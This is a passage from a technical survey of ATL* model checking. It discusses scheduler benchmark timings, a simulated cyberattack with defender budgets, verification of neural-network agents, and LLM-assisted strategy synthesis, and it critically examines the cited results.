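The comparison with MCMAS-SL[1G] uses the scheduler that shares a resource among n processes, the benchmark that Čermák and colleagues introduced in 2015. Their formula requires one strategy of the scheduler that keeps every process from waiting forever. The version for ATL*AS is

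⟨⟨process 1⟩⟩G(wait₁ → F¬wait₁) ∧ … ∧ ⟨⟨process n⟩⟩G(wait_n → F¬wait_n)

This is a different and easier requirement. It splits into n separate games, each with a path formula of constant length whose automaton needs only two states. The scheduler is now also an opponent. A process that can give up its request can satisfy its part of the formula alone by doing so, since that ends the waiting.

The next table sets the new measurements beside those from 2015, in the faster variant with one automaton per process.

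| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G] in 2015 | MCMAS-SL[1G] in 2025 | ATL*AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.12 s | 0.15 s | 0.94 s |
| 3 | 21 | 6 s | 4.0 s | 1.6 s |
| 4 | 49 | 5.6 min | 3.9 min | 3.2 s |
| 5 | 113 | 1.7 h | 1.2 h | 6.9 s |
| 6 | 257 | 23.9 h | 16.9 h | 21.4 s |

With six processes, ATL*AS took 21.4 seconds and MCMAS-SL[1G] took 60,851 seconds, about 2,800 times as long. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute the difference to the smaller automata, the newer game solver and the simpler logic.

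Another possible reason for the gap is that the two tools checked different formulas. For four, five and six processes, the 2025 times for MCMAS-SL[1G] are all about 70% of the 2015 times, as we would expect if it had checked the original formula again on a somewhat faster computer while ATL*AS checked the easier one. The times alone cannot prove this, but they make it unsafe to attribute the factor of 2,800 to the difference between the two programs. Whatever the explanation, the path formulas stay short as processes are added, so the benchmark tests how ATL*AS handles larger models and more formulas, not the doubly exponential growth in running time with formula length.

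### Defending five servers

The most realistic test is a model of a cyberattack, based on the simulation environment CyMARL. One attacker moves between five servers, scans them for weaknesses, breaks in and tries to gain administrator rights. Two defenders can monitor a server, remove a malicious process or restore the whole machine, and each action uses some of their shared budget. The attacker may want to steal data, corrupt files or put a server out of service. Attacks last a fixed number of steps, so the finite-run version applies.

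The attacker's formula was ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩FG compromised₁, where compromised₁ means that the attacker controls server 1. ATL*AS checked it in under an hour on models with over a million states. The defenders' formula, ⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised₁, was used to find how much budget they need in an attack of ten steps.

The answer depends on how the defenders judge evidence. In the model, each defender has a level of suspicion for each server, from 0 to 2, and this level determines which actions it may take there. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tried four rules for turning observations into suspicion:

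| Rule | Suspicion depends on | Minimum budget |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | the weighted evidence, as a share of the maximum | 10 |
| Aggressive | whether any critical sign appears | 12 |
| Conservative | the total weight of the evidence | 14 |
| Diversity | the number of different signs | 14 |

Here FG depends only on the last state, so adding a label for the last step turns the attacker's formula into ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F(end ∧ compromised₁), which is an ATL formula. The test therefore shows that the tool can handle a large and detailed model, but only with an easy formula. The budgets also concern only server 1, although the stated aim was that no server should remain compromised.

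A more serious limitation is that the model gives the defenders too much information. Real defenders see only what their monitoring reveals. In the model, the suspicion levels stop them from, say, restoring a server for no visible reason, but their strategy may otherwise depend on the entire state, including the attacker's position. For example, it can send a defender to monitor the server that the attacker has just entered. The guarantee for a budget of 10 therefore applies only to the approximation, and real defenders with that budget may fail. Negative results do carry over, so a budget of 9 is too small for real defenders under any of the four rules.

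Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli justify the approximation by the undecidability of ATL* for agents with partial information and perfect recall. That result depends on runs of unlimited length. With a limit of ten steps, there are finitely many histories and therefore finitely many strategies, so a program could in principle try them all, but the time required is an obstacle. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that a closely related planning problem, in which two cooperating agents see different things and act for a limited number of steps, is NEXP-complete. In *Imperfect information in alternating-time temporal logic on finite traces*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues directly studied strategic ability in finite games with partial information.

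### Agents that learned their behaviour

Engineers write the agents in all these models by hand. Training an agent instead fixes its strategy, so the question becomes whether that particular strategy guarantees ψ. If the strategy is deterministic and has finite memory, an engineer can build it into the model and check whether all the remaining runs satisfy ψ, which is an ordinary LTL check. The second exponential returns only if at least two other sides still have choices, such as a security team and an attacker who both interact with the trained agent.

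Neural networks add another difficulty because their inputs are usually continuous, which gives the model infinitely many states. In 2020 Michael Akintunde, Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio studied the strategic abilities of agents that perceive through a neural network and choose actions with conventional control logic. According to *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), they turned verification into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it with a tool based on the commercial solver Gurobi.

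The encoding suits networks whose units either pass a value on or output zero, because one yes-or-no variable can represent each unit's choice. Encoding one ten-step run of a network with 200 such units takes about 2,000 of these variables. A program of this kind covers a fixed number of steps, so it can express "within ten steps" but not "infinitely often", and it cannot express most of what distinguishes ATL* from ATL.

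Other work on learned agents has mostly not dealt with coalitions. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers networks with memory, but its formulas describe runs rather than abilities. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) uses the probabilistic modelling language PRISM to examine agents trained to play in turns. It reports that earlier work had covered single agents and cooperating teams but not turn-based agents.

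### Language-model agents

Nobody appears to have checked an ATL or ATL* formula on a system of language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents, and only two of the studies verify systems with several agents. One checks LTL formulas on a single automaton for a group of manufacturing robots. The other treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside one finite-state machine and checks CTL formulas. Neither logic can express what some agents can achieve against others. For negotiating agents, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) replaces model checking with a lighter method that tests individual messages while the agents run.

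Dantas and colleagues see partial information as the realistic case because language-model agents do not observe one another's reasoning. Under partial information, model checking ATL with perfect recall is undecidable unless the number of steps is limited. They also report that when language models translated requirements into LTL, between 44% and 86% of the formulas had the intended meaning, depending on how the translation resolved ambiguities. Even a correct checker gives a misleading answer if the formula is wrong, and ATL* adds another source of error because the translator must also choose the right coalition.

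Language models have also been used in strategic verification to find strategies. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find natural strategies, which are short lists of rules of length at most k. Checking one list is easy, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with k. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B proposes a list, and the model checker VITAMIN tests it. If the list fails, the language model receives the checker's diagnosis and tries again.

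In a test on 1,411 instances, the outcome was right in 92%. The language model proposed a losing strategy in 41 instances, and in 72 it found no strategy even though the coalition could win with unrestricted strategies. An older tool that tries every list timed out at 14 states with a coalition of three agents. The new tool handled a model with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and k = 100 in about 200 seconds.

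An exhaustive search can prove that no short strategy exists, but the language model cannot. When the language model finds no strategy, the program runs an ordinary ATL check. If even unrestricted strategies fail, the answer "no" is certain. If they succeed, a short strategy may or may not exist, so some of the 72 apparent misses may be cases where there is none. Positive answers do not have this uncertainty, because VITAMIN has verified every strategy that the program accepts. The length of text that the language model can process also limits the method, since the prompt has to contain the whole model being checked, state by state.
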